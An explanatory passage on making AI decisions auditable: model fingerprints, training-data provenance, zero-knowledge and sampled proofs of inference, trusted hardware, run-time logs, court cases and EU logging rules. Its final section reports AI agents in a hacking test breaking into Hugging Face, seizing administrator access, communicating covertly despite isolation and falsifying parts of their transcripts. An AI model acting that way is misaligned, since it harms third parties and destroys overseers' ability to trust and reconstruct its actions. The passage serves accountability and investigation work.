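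Azarang also examined the documentation of 47 platforms that companies use to release software or run models and agents. By default, none of them recorded a fingerprint covering everything that shapes an AI system's behaviour, including the model version, instructions, tools and settings. Of the 27 that run models or agents, 16 gave the whole combination a fixed version number, but staff could still change which version a label such as "production" pointed to. The survey may have missed features that the platforms' public documentation does not describe.

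A bank that rents its model cannot fingerprint the weights, because it never receives them. Azarang cites a study, *Silent Updates*, of nine companies that offer their own models online and seven that host models. None published enough information for an outsider to verify that the model in service was the one in its documentation. The bank can record the model name the supplier gave, the date and the answers to a fixed set of test questions. If the answers change noticeably while the name stays the same, the bank has grounds to ask the supplier what happened.

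Azarang wants companies to use such records before release as well as after a complaint. Software would compare fingerprints and dates, and block a release if the system differed in a relevant way from the one the company tested, or if the approval came before the evidence it was supposed to be based on. This check could show that the head of digital services approved the right version after its tests, but not whether she read the results.

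### Recording how training used each example

An audit trail might show that the bank trained version 14 on dataset 9. But developers often hold some examples back for testing, and those do not affect the weights. The ombudsman investigating the branch that recorded debts wrongly therefore needs to know whether that branch's loans were used for training. Chen and colleagues designed a system called FG-Trac to record this for each example.

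FG-Trac records whether an example was used for training or testing, and it logs training events with their times and the model version. In networks that combine several kinds of data, such as scans and clinical notes, it can also record which kind received more attention. At selected points during training, it estimates how each example affected a prediction. For a training example *z* and a disputed case *t*, the score is

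*I*(*z*, *t*) = Σ ∇*L*(*t*, *θ*ₖ) · ∇*L*(*z*, *θ*ₖ)

where *θ*ₖ is the set of weights in the *k*th saved copy of the model and the sum runs over all the saved copies. This is a version of TracIn, and a positive score means that a training step on *z* would also have lowered the loss on *t*.

To protect the records, FG-Trac arranges their fingerprints in a Merkle tree. It combines the fingerprints in pairs, computes a new fingerprint for each pair, and repeats this until only one is left, called the root. The developer publishes the root on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single participant can secretly rewrite. To show that an entry belongs to a log of a million, the developer needs to supply only about 20 other fingerprints, which an auditor can use to recompute the root. The applicant could therefore check the entries about her own past loans without seeing anyone else's.

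Most of the computing goes into the influence scores. With five saved copies of the bank's network and 200,000 loans, FG-Trac would have to calculate a million gradients to score every loan against one refusal. That is about as much work as five more passes through the training data, which is practical for the bank but not for a developer with trillions of tokens. Chen and colleagues tested FG-Trac on a convolutional network, a type common in image recognition, and on a network that combined several kinds of data, but not on a large language model. Their evaluation included two medical datasets, and the logging did not reduce prediction accuracy.

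The published root protects the scores from later changes but does not make them more accurate, and methods like TracIn often rank the wrong examples highest. FG-Trac protects privacy by replacing each person's identifier with its SHA-256 fingerprint, but if the identifier is an eight-digit customer number, anyone who obtains the log can fingerprint all 100 million possibilities and find the match. The root also does not show that the log describes the training that took place. To check that, an auditor has to repeat the computation or obtain a proof of it, perhaps a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals nothing about the data beyond the truth of the claim.

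### Why a repeated run can give a different result

An auditor can check a record by repeating the computation it describes. If the result is the same, the auditor does not have to trust whoever wrote the record. The bank's small network is easy to check this way, but a language model often gives different answers when a customer asks the same question twice, even though its weights have not changed.

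One cause is that the software, by design, usually picks each token at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities. The random choices depend on a starting number called a seed, so a developer who records the seed can repeat them. The software can also avoid this randomness by always picking the most probable token.

Answers can still vary after that because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 1,008 and rounds this to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but the order of addition still affects the last ones. A server processes many customers' requests together, and the number of requests in a group can change the order of addition. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny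 rounding difference can change which one is ranked as most probable, and the rest of the answer may then change too.

In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab reported sending the same request to an open-weight model 1,000 times, always taking the most probable token, and getting 80 different answers. Its engineers then rewrote the underlying calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the other requests processed in the same batch. After this change, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the model ran more slowly. The method requires control over the server, so a bank that rents its model cannot apply it without the supplier's help.

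If BankGPT gives different advice when investigators repeat the customer's question, this alone doesn't show that anyone falsified the log. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) recommends checking whether recorded seeds are enough to reproduce a system's results. If they are not and an investigation may need the results, the guideline recommends that developers store the intermediate values of the computation or justify not doing so. For a large language model, storing these values for every answer would take an enormous amount of space. Storing the answer itself takes much less space and shows what BankGPT told the customer, but not why.

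Repeating the training of a large model is much harder. IBM spent $2 million on the final pre-training run alone for a comparatively small model. An exact repetition also requires the same data in the same order, and the same software, starting weights and type of hardware. Web pages in the data may have since disappeared, and a run on tens of thousands of chips may have stopped and restarted many times after faults. Small differences in rounding can also make the weights drift apart over many updates, because each update starts from the result of the previous one.

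If a developer saved copies of the model during training, an auditor can check part of the training without repeating all of it. The auditor starts from one saved copy, repeats the updates up to the next, and compares the resulting weights with those in the next saved copy. This takes a small fraction of the computation of a full run, but the developer must have kept the data for that stretch in its original order. Unless the training software produces identical results every time, the auditor must also decide how large a difference could be due to rounding.

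## Proving that records are true without revealing the system

An auditor who repeats a computation needs the weights and the data, and developers rarely want to share either. The bank may regard its network as a trade secret, and the loan records used for training contain other customers' financial details. But an auditor who cannot see the network has to trust the bank about which version is in use. The bank could submit version 14 for the audit and use version 15 to decide applications. Cryptography lets the bank prove which version produced a decision while keeping the network secret.

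### One refusal with a proof attached

The bank first publishes a commitment, which hides its rule from everyone else and prevents the bank from changing it later. A SHA-256 fingerprint of the rule almost does this, but anyone could uncover a simple rule by fingerprinting every possible limit, as with the eight-digit customer numbers. The bank therefore mixes a long, secret random number into the text before fingerprinting it.

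The bank also needs a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. With both tools, a refusal could go like this:

1. Before it accepts applications, the bank commits to version 14 and the cut-off of 500, and lodges the commitment with the regulator.
2. The applicant submits her facts and keeps a copy.
3. The bank runs the model and refuses her.
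4. With the letter, the bank sends a proof that the committed model gives a score below 500 for these facts.
5. She, or the ombudsman, runs a checking program on the commitment, the facts and the proof.

The regulator holds the commitment because everyone has to see the same one. Otherwise, the bank could write a separate model for each applicant and show each of them a different commitment.

### How the proof works

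The weighted sum of 601 predictors is simple enough to show the mathematics. For each weight *w*, the bank picks a secret random number *r* and publishes

*C* = *g*ʷ *h*ʳ

where *g* and *h* are public numbers and all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by a large prime. Torben Pedersen introduced this kind of commitment in 1991. Multiplying two commitments adds their contents, and raising one to the power *x* multiplies its contents by *x*. Anyone who knows the applicant's facts can therefore raise each commitment to the power of the matching fact, multiply the results, and obtain a commitment to her score without learning the weights or the score.

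In a small example, the prime is 23, *g* = 2 and *h* = 3. If the weights are 3 and 2 and the random numbers are 4 and 5, the commitments are 4 and 6. For an applicant whose facts are 2 and 1, an outsider computes 4² × 6 = 96, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 23. The bank knows that her score is 8 and that the random numbers combine to 13, and 2⁸ × 3¹³ also leaves a remainder of 4. With a prime hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a practical way to calculate the weights from the commitments.

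The bank could now reveal the score of 496 and the combined random number for anyone to check. But each exact score gives an equation in the weights, so 601 sufficiently different applicants could pool their scores and solve for every weight. To avoid this, the bank proves only that the score is below 500. It writes 499 − 496 = 3 as a nine-digit binary number, commits to each digit, and proves that each one is 0 or 1. The verifier combines the digits' commitments and checks that the result matches a commitment to 499 minus the score. Nine binary digits cannot represent a negative number, so the bank could not do this for a score of 500 or more.

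To prove that a digit is 0, which means that its commitment is *C* = *h*ʳ, the bank and the verifier exchange three messages:

1. The bank picks a random number *k* and sends *A* = *h*ᵏ.
2. The verifier sends a random number *c*.
3. The bank replies with *z* = *k* + *cr*, and the verifier checks that *h*ᶻ = *A* × *C*ᶜ.

If the digit is not 0, the bank can give a correct reply only if it guessed *c* in advance, which is practically impossible when *c* can take 2¹²⁸ values. The verifier learns nothing about *r* because the random *k* masks it. A slightly longer exchange proves that a digit is either 0 or 1 without revealing which. The bank can also compute *c* by hashing the other numbers instead of waiting for the verifier, which turns the exchange into a file that anyone can check years later.

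Proofs about a neural network's computation need additional techniques. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira et al., 2025) describes the usual approach, in which software rewrites the computation as a long series of additions and multiplications and proves that each one is correct. The operation max(0, ·) is neither an addition nor a multiplication, so the prover shows that each input and output appear together in a table of permitted pairs.

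### Procedural regularity

In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Kroll and six colleagues from computer science and law argued for using these tools on official decisions. They wanted decision-makers to be able to prove procedural regularity, which means applying the same announced rule to everyone and not designing it to disadvantage a particular person. In the US diversity visa lottery, for example, the government could commit to its program and its source of random numbers before the draw, and entrants could then check their own results without seeing anyone else's data.

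They argued that publishing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. An entrant who reads the published code still cannot tell whether the government ran it. The commitment and the proof establish that it did. But if the rule stays secret, "announced" means only that the bank fixed it before the applicant applied, and she still does not know what it is.

### What a proof costs a lender

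Scaramuzza and colleagues built a framework called ZKMLOps around a case much like the bank's, in which a financial institution has to show an auditing company that its credit scores come from the approved model. They tested it on a network with 7,800 weights for a public German credit dataset. On a desktop workstation, a 21-kilobyte proof took 0.74 seconds to make and 0.15 seconds to check. Running the network without a proof took 6.7 millionths of a second, so making the proof took roughly 100,000 times as long.

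That ratio matters less than it seems because the starting point is so small. In tests of five image-recognition networks with 0.4 to 3.5 million weights, run once per network, each proof took about 7.8 seconds. The times hardly differ because the software padded all five computations to the same size. The bank's network has 1.6 million weights. If each of its proofs also took 7.8 seconds, proofs for 100,000 applications a year would occupy one workstation for about nine days.

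The proof covers a version of the network with rounded numbers, and Scaramuzza and colleagues put the relative error at up to 0.1%. An error of that size could turn a score of 499.8 into 500.3, so the bank should make its decisions with the same rounded version.

They also warn of a "deployment integrity" gap. If the bank makes proofs only when an auditor asks, it can keep the approved model for audits and use another for customers. Their remedies include running the live system on trusted hardware and keeping a hash chain of every input and output tied to the commitment. A proof in every refusal letter would also close the gap for recipients, because it would show that the committed model refuses them too, whatever software the bank ran.

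### Proofs for language models

Until recently such proofs were far too slow for language models. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on more efficient ways to verify a model's answers, cites a system called zkLLM that took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, proving a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days.

Rounding is a second obstacle. Proofs use exact whole numbers, but an ordinary server adds rounded numbers, and its output can depend on the order in which it adds them. Researchers have tried changing the model that customers use, writing proofs for a substitute model instead, and tolerating small errors.

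*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) replaces the language model with a whole-number version in which the inputs fix every rounding step, and the provider has to serve that version. A proof covers the whole reply, including where it stopped and any random choices, which depend on a seed that the provider did not pick. For Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion weights, the whole-number version chose the same most probable token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Whole-number versions of two newer models of similar size scored up to 1.7 points lower than the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. The proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them would reveal the weights. He therefore recommends the system for auditing models whose weights are already public.

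FlashProve, which Anthropic released with its *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), hides the weights and works with a much larger model. Its developers tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion weights, of which about 17 billion are active for any one token. Committing to the model takes about 39 minutes, and the commitment can then be reused for roughly 16 million requests, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). An earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), which cites Anthropic's report.

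FlashProve proves the computation of a whole-number stand-in for the model, whose output can differ from that of the model customers use. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies from ordinary software matched the stand-in's most probable token at every position. An honest provider that kept its usual software would therefore fail a strict check. A looser check accepts other tokens but gives a weaker guarantee. In the main benchmark, FlashProve proved only one generated token per request, within a limit of 1,024 tokens. Ticong notes that Anthropic has not announced any use of the prototype in its commercial services.

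Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, a preprint by an independent researcher, leaves the provider's software alone. The software records its intermediate results, and the provider later proves that a random selection of them is correct to within rounding error. If a share *σ* of the computation is bad, *k* random checks catch at least one bad piece with probability

1 − (1 − *σ*)ᵏ

With a threshold of *σ* = 0.5 and *k* = 105, a cheating provider escapes detection with a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁵. The probability must be this low because a provider can generate many proofs privately and publish only one that happens to pass. Even after 2⁶⁴ attempts, the chance of success stays below 2⁻⁴⁰. At this default setting, however, a provider could skip just under half of the computation in every reply and still pass. Lowering the threshold from 50% to 10% raises the total number of checks from 315 to 2,073.

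| System | Model tested | Proving speed on one GPU | Time or GPU use relative to ordinary computation | Proof size | Hides the weights | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sable | 32 billion weights | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds | 41 to 50 times | 135 MiB | No | Solberg |
| FlashProve | 400 billion weights, 17 billion active | About 110 tokens a second | 72 to 94 times | 19 MB | Yes | Help Net Security |
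| FlashProve-Next | 0.6 billion weights | One reply in about 570 seconds | About 103 times | 8 MiB | By design, but the security proof is incomplete | Song |

The ratios use different baselines, so they can't be used to rank the systems. Proving every chatbot reply would still take a lot of computation with any of the three, and Song suggests proving a random 1% of replies. An audit needs far fewer proofs. An evaluator could ask for a proof with each test answer, and customers could later ask for proofs against the same commitment. If both sets of proofs verify, the audit's findings apply to the model that customers use.

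Someone who accepts such a proof must trust the mathematics and the checking program, but not the provider. Some systems, including the one Scaramuzza and colleagues chose for their credit case, also depend on a setup procedure whose organisers could forge proofs if they kept a secret number. Anthropic's collaborators used Lean, software for checking mathematical proofs, to verify FlashProve's protocol. Help Net Security reports that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match.

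### Proofs about training

A proof of a refusal does not show where the committed weights came from. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud defined a "proof of training data" as any procedure by which a developer convinces a verifier which data produced a model. Their methods build on the check in which an auditor repeats the training between two saved copies of the model. The developer commits to the random seed in advance, so it cannot pick starting weights or a data order that would support a false account. The verifier also uses the fact that a model fits examples unusually well for a short time after training on them. If the loss on the claimed examples does not drop between the saved copies, the developer may not have used them.

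This verifier receives the data and the saved copies, so the developer has to trust it to keep them secret, and the public has to trust its verdict. Zero-knowledge versions would remove both requirements. Scaramuzza and colleagues describe one, ZKAudit, which proves facts about the training and data of image classifiers and recommender systems without disclosing either. One use is a copyright check.

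For language models, *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that committing to the weights and producing a proof for a single test of 512 tokens takes from 15.7 seconds for a model with 125 million weights to 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion. At the slower rate, working through 15 trillion training tokens would take over 100,000 years on one machine, so a proof for a large model has to rely on samples or on much faster methods.

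A proof of training could show that version 14 of the bank's model came from the committed loan records and no others, but not that the branch had recorded its customers' debts correctly.

### Audits inside trusted hardware

Some processors contain a trusted execution environment, an isolated area designed so that even the machine's owner cannot read its contents. The processor computes a fingerprint of the program loaded there and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. The signed fingerprint is called an attestation.

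Suppose an auditor wants to run confidential test questions on a developer's secret model. The auditor and developer agree on a testing program and load it into the protected area. The developer then sends it the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends it the encrypted questions. The program runs the test and releases only the score, a fingerprint of the model and the attestation. Neither side sees the other's material. If the public service also runs in a protected area, customers can compare its model's fingerprint with the one in the audit.

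The model can run in its usual form, with only a small slowdown. Song cites measurements on an Nvidia H100 in which protection reduced tokens processed per second by 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15.4% with one. The verifier has to trust the chip manufacturer's keys and firmware, and assume that nobody can extract secrets by measuring the chip's timing or power use. Scaramuzza and colleagues point out that a hardware flaw could expose the weights and also allow false results. They recommend trusted hardware where the verifier accepts this dependence on the manufacturer. For busy services, they prefer to prove only a sample of the decisions, and they reserve full proofs for audits of single decisions that someone may need to recheck much later.

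### A discriminatory model that passes

Suppose a lender's model deducts 15 points from everyone who lives in one district. The lender commits to the model before the first application and uses it for everybody. An applicant from that district scores 496 instead of 511 and is refused. The refusal comes with a valid proof that the lender followed its procedure, but because the proof is zero-knowledge, it also conceals the deduction.

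Kroll and his co-authors recognised this limit and treated discrimination as a separate problem from procedural regularity. An auditor could still find the deduction with paired applications. Proofs make that test more useful by showing that the tested model is the one used to refuse real applicants. Proofs would not have exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating, although Scaramuzza and colleagues cite the case as a reason for such audits. The cars ran the same software in the laboratory and on the road, so a proof that the software was identical would have succeeded.

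The lender could also prove something about the model's content. Using the commitments described above, it could open the commitment to the district's weight to show that the weight is zero. But rent may still act as a proxy for the district, as it did when the bank deleted that input. A proof about outcomes is harder to evade. For instance, the lender could prove that refusal rates for two groups differ by at most two percentage points on a committed set of applications. Scaramuzza and colleagues describe an existing system that verifies such fairness measures without revealing the model or its data.

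Someone still has to choose the groups, the measure, the limit and the applications. Li and colleagues make this point about cryptographic audits in general, which can prove that an agreed test ran correctly but don't assess the choice of test. If the lender chooses the test alone, it can pick one that its model passes.

A proof also doesn't show that the facts about the applicant are correct. If the credit register returned another customer's debts, the lender can still prove that its model refuses someone with those debts. The applicant can discover the mistake only if the letter lists the facts the lender used.

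## Reconstructing what a deployed system did

To find out whether the credit register sent the lender another customer's debts, someone has to check what the lender's software received that day. This requires a run-time log, a record that a system writes while it is in use. The log covers what the finished system did with a particular application, while an audit trail covers how the lender built, approved and changed its model.

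### What the log of one refusal has to contain

Suppose the bank now uses an AI agent for its loans. The agent collects the documents, passes the facts to version 14 of the scoring network and drafts a letter, which a loan officer approves. To reconstruct a refusal, an ombudsman needs seven kinds of log entry, each with an exact time.

| Entry | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
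| Input | The application form and three payslips, as submitted | Whether the applicant made a mistake on the form |
| Model version | Fingerprint of version 14, and the supplier's name for the rented language model | Which models to test |
| Configuration | The agent's instructions, the cut-off of 500 and the random seed | Whether the bank's settings affected the result |
| Retrieved documents | A copy of the credit register's reply | Whether the debts were hers |
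| Actions | The agent reads two payslips and discards the third as unreadable | Whether it ignored evidence in her favour |
| Output | The score of 496 and the draft letter | Whether the letter matches the score |
| Human intervention | The loan officer opens the file and approves the refusal 20 seconds later | Whether a person reviewed the case |

The bank has to store a copy of the register's reply because a link would lead to the current data, which may have been corrected since. With the copy, the ombudsman can run version 14 on the original data and should get 496 again. If version 14 gives a score above 500 with the correct debts, the register's error decided the case. The bank also has to keep the original letter because the language model may word it differently on a second run.

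An agent can also misreport what it did. If its summary mentions a query to the register but the register has no record of one, the summary is probably false. Entries about actions should therefore come from the software that carries them out, not from the agent's account.

Storage is unlikely to stop a lender from keeping all this. At 2 megabytes per application, 100,000 applications a year would take up 200 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop.

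### Flight recorders and the ethical black box

Airliners have carried run-time logs for decades. A flight data recorder stores at least the last 25 hours of readings such as altitude, airspeed and control positions, and a cockpit voice recorder stores what the crew said. Regulators require specific readings, so investigators know what a recorder should contain. After a crash, a public investigation authority takes charge of the recorders, and the airline does not decide who may read them.

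In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots and other autonomous systems carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder, which would continuously record sensor readings and relevant internal states. They argued that investigators would need this record to discover how and why a robot caused an accident. Without it, Winfield said, it would be "more or less impossible to tell what happened", as quoted in Futurism's *Experts Want Robots to Have an "Ethical Black Box" That Explains Their Decision-Making*. According to the Responsible Technology Institute's *The open standard on the ethical black box for robots*, the researchers call the box "ethical" because they think deploying social robots without one would be irresponsible.

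The researchers later built and tested several recorders, including one for the e-puck, a small robot, and one for a robot called MIRO (Robohub, *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box*, 2022). Winfield, van Maris and colleagues then drafted an open standard for such devices in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022). The standard covers data from the sensors and the actuators (the motors and other parts that move the robot), as well as the decisions of the control software.

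If a robot hits someone, this record could show that its camera had a clear view of the person, that the software detected nobody and that the motors kept running. The investigator would then know that the fault lay in detection rather than braking. If a neural network did the detecting, the record would not explain why it missed the person. A recorder also helps little if the manufacturer holds the only readable copy and does not hand it over, which happened after a fatal crash in Florida.

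### *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance software, switched on. He looked down for a phone he had dropped, and the car hit a parked vehicle and the couple standing next to it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

After a crash, a Tesla's computer packs its Autopilot data into a file called a snapshot and sends it to the company, which can use it to make a video of what the car detected and planned. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* (*Washington Post*) that after one fatal crash, the car uploaded its snapshot immediately and Tesla's system confirmed that it had arrived. The car then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas routinely did.

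Benavides Leon's family sued Tesla in 2021, and Angulo sued in 2022. In May 2023, the plaintiffs began asking for the crash data. The US District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) recounts the dispute that followed. Tesla said it had searched its servers for two identifiers that should have led to the snapshot, found neither, and concluded that the car had never sent it. In August 2024, the plaintiffs obtained the car's control units from the Florida Highway Patrol. Their experts recovered the entire snapshot from a chip, along with proof that Tesla had received it.

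Tesla then admitted that it had the data all along, but called its failure to find it a reasonable mistake or, at worst, negligence. The plaintiffs alleged that the company had tried to destroy the evidence. According to Thadani and Siddiqui, a software engineer and manager from the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken action to delete the copy in the central database. Judge Beth Bloom did not find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but she ordered the company to reimburse the plaintiffs for recovering the data.

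The recovered data showed that the car detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. At 62 mph, the speed given in Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash*, it would have covered these distances in about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. Both sides relied on the resulting video. Tesla's lawyer argued that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road, and the plaintiffs' lawyer argued that the car had failed to warn him that the road was ending. The data showed what the car had detected but not why the software planned a path through the parked vehicle, and the jury still had to decide who should have acted on the detections.

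In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Jalopnik lists compensatory damages of $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages for the two together. In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla has asked a federal appeals court to overturn it, according to *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026).

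It is unclear how much the missing data influenced the jury. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) mentions the suggestions that data was deleted when discussing the punitive damages. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025), two experts on vehicle data, one of them Koopman from the Toyota case, pointed to Tesla's weak monitoring of drivers and its failure to keep Autopilot off unsuitable roads, rather than the missing data, to explain the size of the verdict.

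The plaintiffs got the snapshot only because the police had kept the wrecked car's parts for five years and a specialist could read a file marked for deletion. The specialist, a hacker known as greentheonly, told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened its controls and that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today. After an air accident, investigators could have obtained the recorder without the manufacturer's cooperation.

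### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires companies to prepare for such disputes. Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, high-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. Software that assesses people's creditworthiness counts as high-risk, so this requirement applies to the bank's network.

Article 12 states what the logs are for but mostly leaves their content open. appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping*, a guide to compliance, lists four purposes:

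- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk
- identifying situations that may lead to a substantial modification of the system
- helping the provider, the company that supplies the system, to monitor it after release
- helping the deployer, the organisation that uses it, to monitor its operation.

The guide advises providers to choose what to log based on their risk assessment and the system's intended purpose. The Act sets a minimum list only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Those logs must include the times of use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Lending systems have no such list, so a provider whose risk assessment overlooked the possibility of confusing one customer with another might decide not to store the credit register's replies.

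Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. The period may be longer in sectors such as finance, according to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 12*. Article 21 lets regulators demand the logs from a provider but gives no such right to a refused applicant.

Six months is short compared with the time a lawsuit takes. Benavides Leon's family sued almost two years after the crash, and the plaintiffs first requested the data after four years. If a six-month retention rule like the EU's had been the only one that applied, Tesla could have legally deleted the snapshot before anyone sued.

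The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed the duties of providers and deployers of high-risk systems, according to *The National Law Review*'s *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

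Two technical standards should eventually provide the missing detail. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for AI system logging, calls for log entries linked to the system's design decisions, data flows and governance controls, according to a summary by VDE, a German association of electrical engineers. *prEN 18229-1* (2026), from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, refers to ISO/IEC 24970, and its record-keeping chapter includes requirements for identifying which events to log. It is a draft for comment and may change.

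*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June 2026 that neither text was finished, though the international standard had reached its final draft. The catalogue entry for the European edition, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), gives a planned publication date of 14 June 2027. That would leave lenders and their suppliers less than six months before their duties begin. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, already refers to both drafts in its guide to records, so companies have something to work from, although the requirements may still change.

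### Retention against privacy

Keeping logs for longer would help the ombudsman, but the log of a single loan application contains payslips, debts and the name of an employer. Each extra year of storage increases the amount of personal data that thieves could steal or staff could read out of curiosity. EU data-protection law also requires organisations to delete personal data once they no longer need it for its purpose.

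A US court faced this conflict in the *New York Times* case against OpenAI. When a user deletes a ChatGPT conversation, OpenAI normally erases it within 30 days. The newspapers feared that these deletions would destroy evidence of ChatGPT reproducing their articles. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including conversations that users had deleted and those that privacy laws would have required it to erase. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, almost none of whom were involved in the lawsuit.

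OpenAI objected, but the district judge upheld the order in June. OpenAI's general duty to save new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, though it had to keep the ones it had already saved. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the newspapers a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and the district judge upheld that order in January 2026.

A random sample of this size is well suited to the newspapers' question. If ChatGPT reproduced an article in 1 conversation out of 10,000, the sample would contain about 2,000 examples, enough to estimate the rate to within about 4%. The sample would be nearly useless to a customer complaining about one conversation. If OpenAI held 20 billion conversations, the chance that the sample included hers would be 1 in 1,000.

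A lender that has to answer individual complaints therefore needs a full log of each decision, at least for a time. It can limit the intrusion on applicants' privacy by encrypting each log separately, recording who opens it, and deleting it when the complaint period ends, unless the applicant has disputed the decision.

### Investigating the Hugging Face attack

One person can read the log of a loan application, but in the summer of 2026 investigators had to reconstruct the behaviour of more than a thousand agents, some of which had worked for days. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills, when some of the agents taking it broke into Hugging Face's systems. *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, published by The Decoder, reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days in its own forensic analysis.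 OpenAI took at least a week after the first signs of trouble to discover that its own models were responsible.

OpenAI let three outsiders examine its records. Two came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They spent six days at the company over three visits and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Their evidence came mainly from two sources:

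- One was a message board that agents had improvised, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. Its 1.2 million entries contained more than 70,000 messages and files.
- The other was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each with the written reasoning and actions of one agent.

From these, the investigators concluded that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had taken part in the attack.

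To estimate how much was missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. But most transcripts had small gaps, so they believed they had a bit over 90% of the activity itself. Even if they had traced all 100 messages, a sample of that size could only show with 95% confidence that the true share was above about 97%. The check also started from messages on the board, so it could not detect agents that had communicated only elsewhere.

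Agents could have changed the record of the board before anyone copied it. OpenAI says that by 19 July agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the board, and it copied the record on 20 July. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages significantly but could not rule it out. They also found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts. A company can reduce this risk by immediately sending each log entry to a separate system that the agents cannot reach.

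The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each agent's run but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the action times with the time and computing power available. The investigators therefore estimated them and checked their method against exact times that OpenAI had retrieved for 20 actions. Errors in these estimates matter when hundreds of agents work in parallel, because an investigator needs the order of events to tell whether one agent copied another or did the same thing independently.

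Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. Even at one million tokens each, reading all 1,300 at 250 words a minute would take one person more than 30 working years. The investigators therefore delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, using computing worth about $400,000 that OpenAI provided free. These agents made serious mistakes. One missed a large amount of data when drawing an early graph, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reviewing. About 5% of the agents in the attack were also running GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR acknowledged that it might not have noticed if the model had lied in its analysis.

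A month before publishing these findings, METR described what a thorough investigation would need. The Decoder's summary of those proposals can be compared with what the investigators got.

| What METR wanted | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| Permission to run every model involved | No access to the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
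| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | Outside the agreed scope |
| Ideally, retraining without parts of the data to find causes | Outside the agreed scope |
| Weeks or months | Six days on site |

OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the main model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators therefore could not repeat a run with one condition changed, unlike the ombudsman, who can do this with the bank's network. Their agreement with OpenAI also limited them to seven questions about events up to 13 July, although agents compromised more of OpenAI's systems after that date.

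OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report and allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. According to a statement at the front, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, apart from redactions noted in the text. One noted redaction concerned how OpenAI had trained and used the main model.

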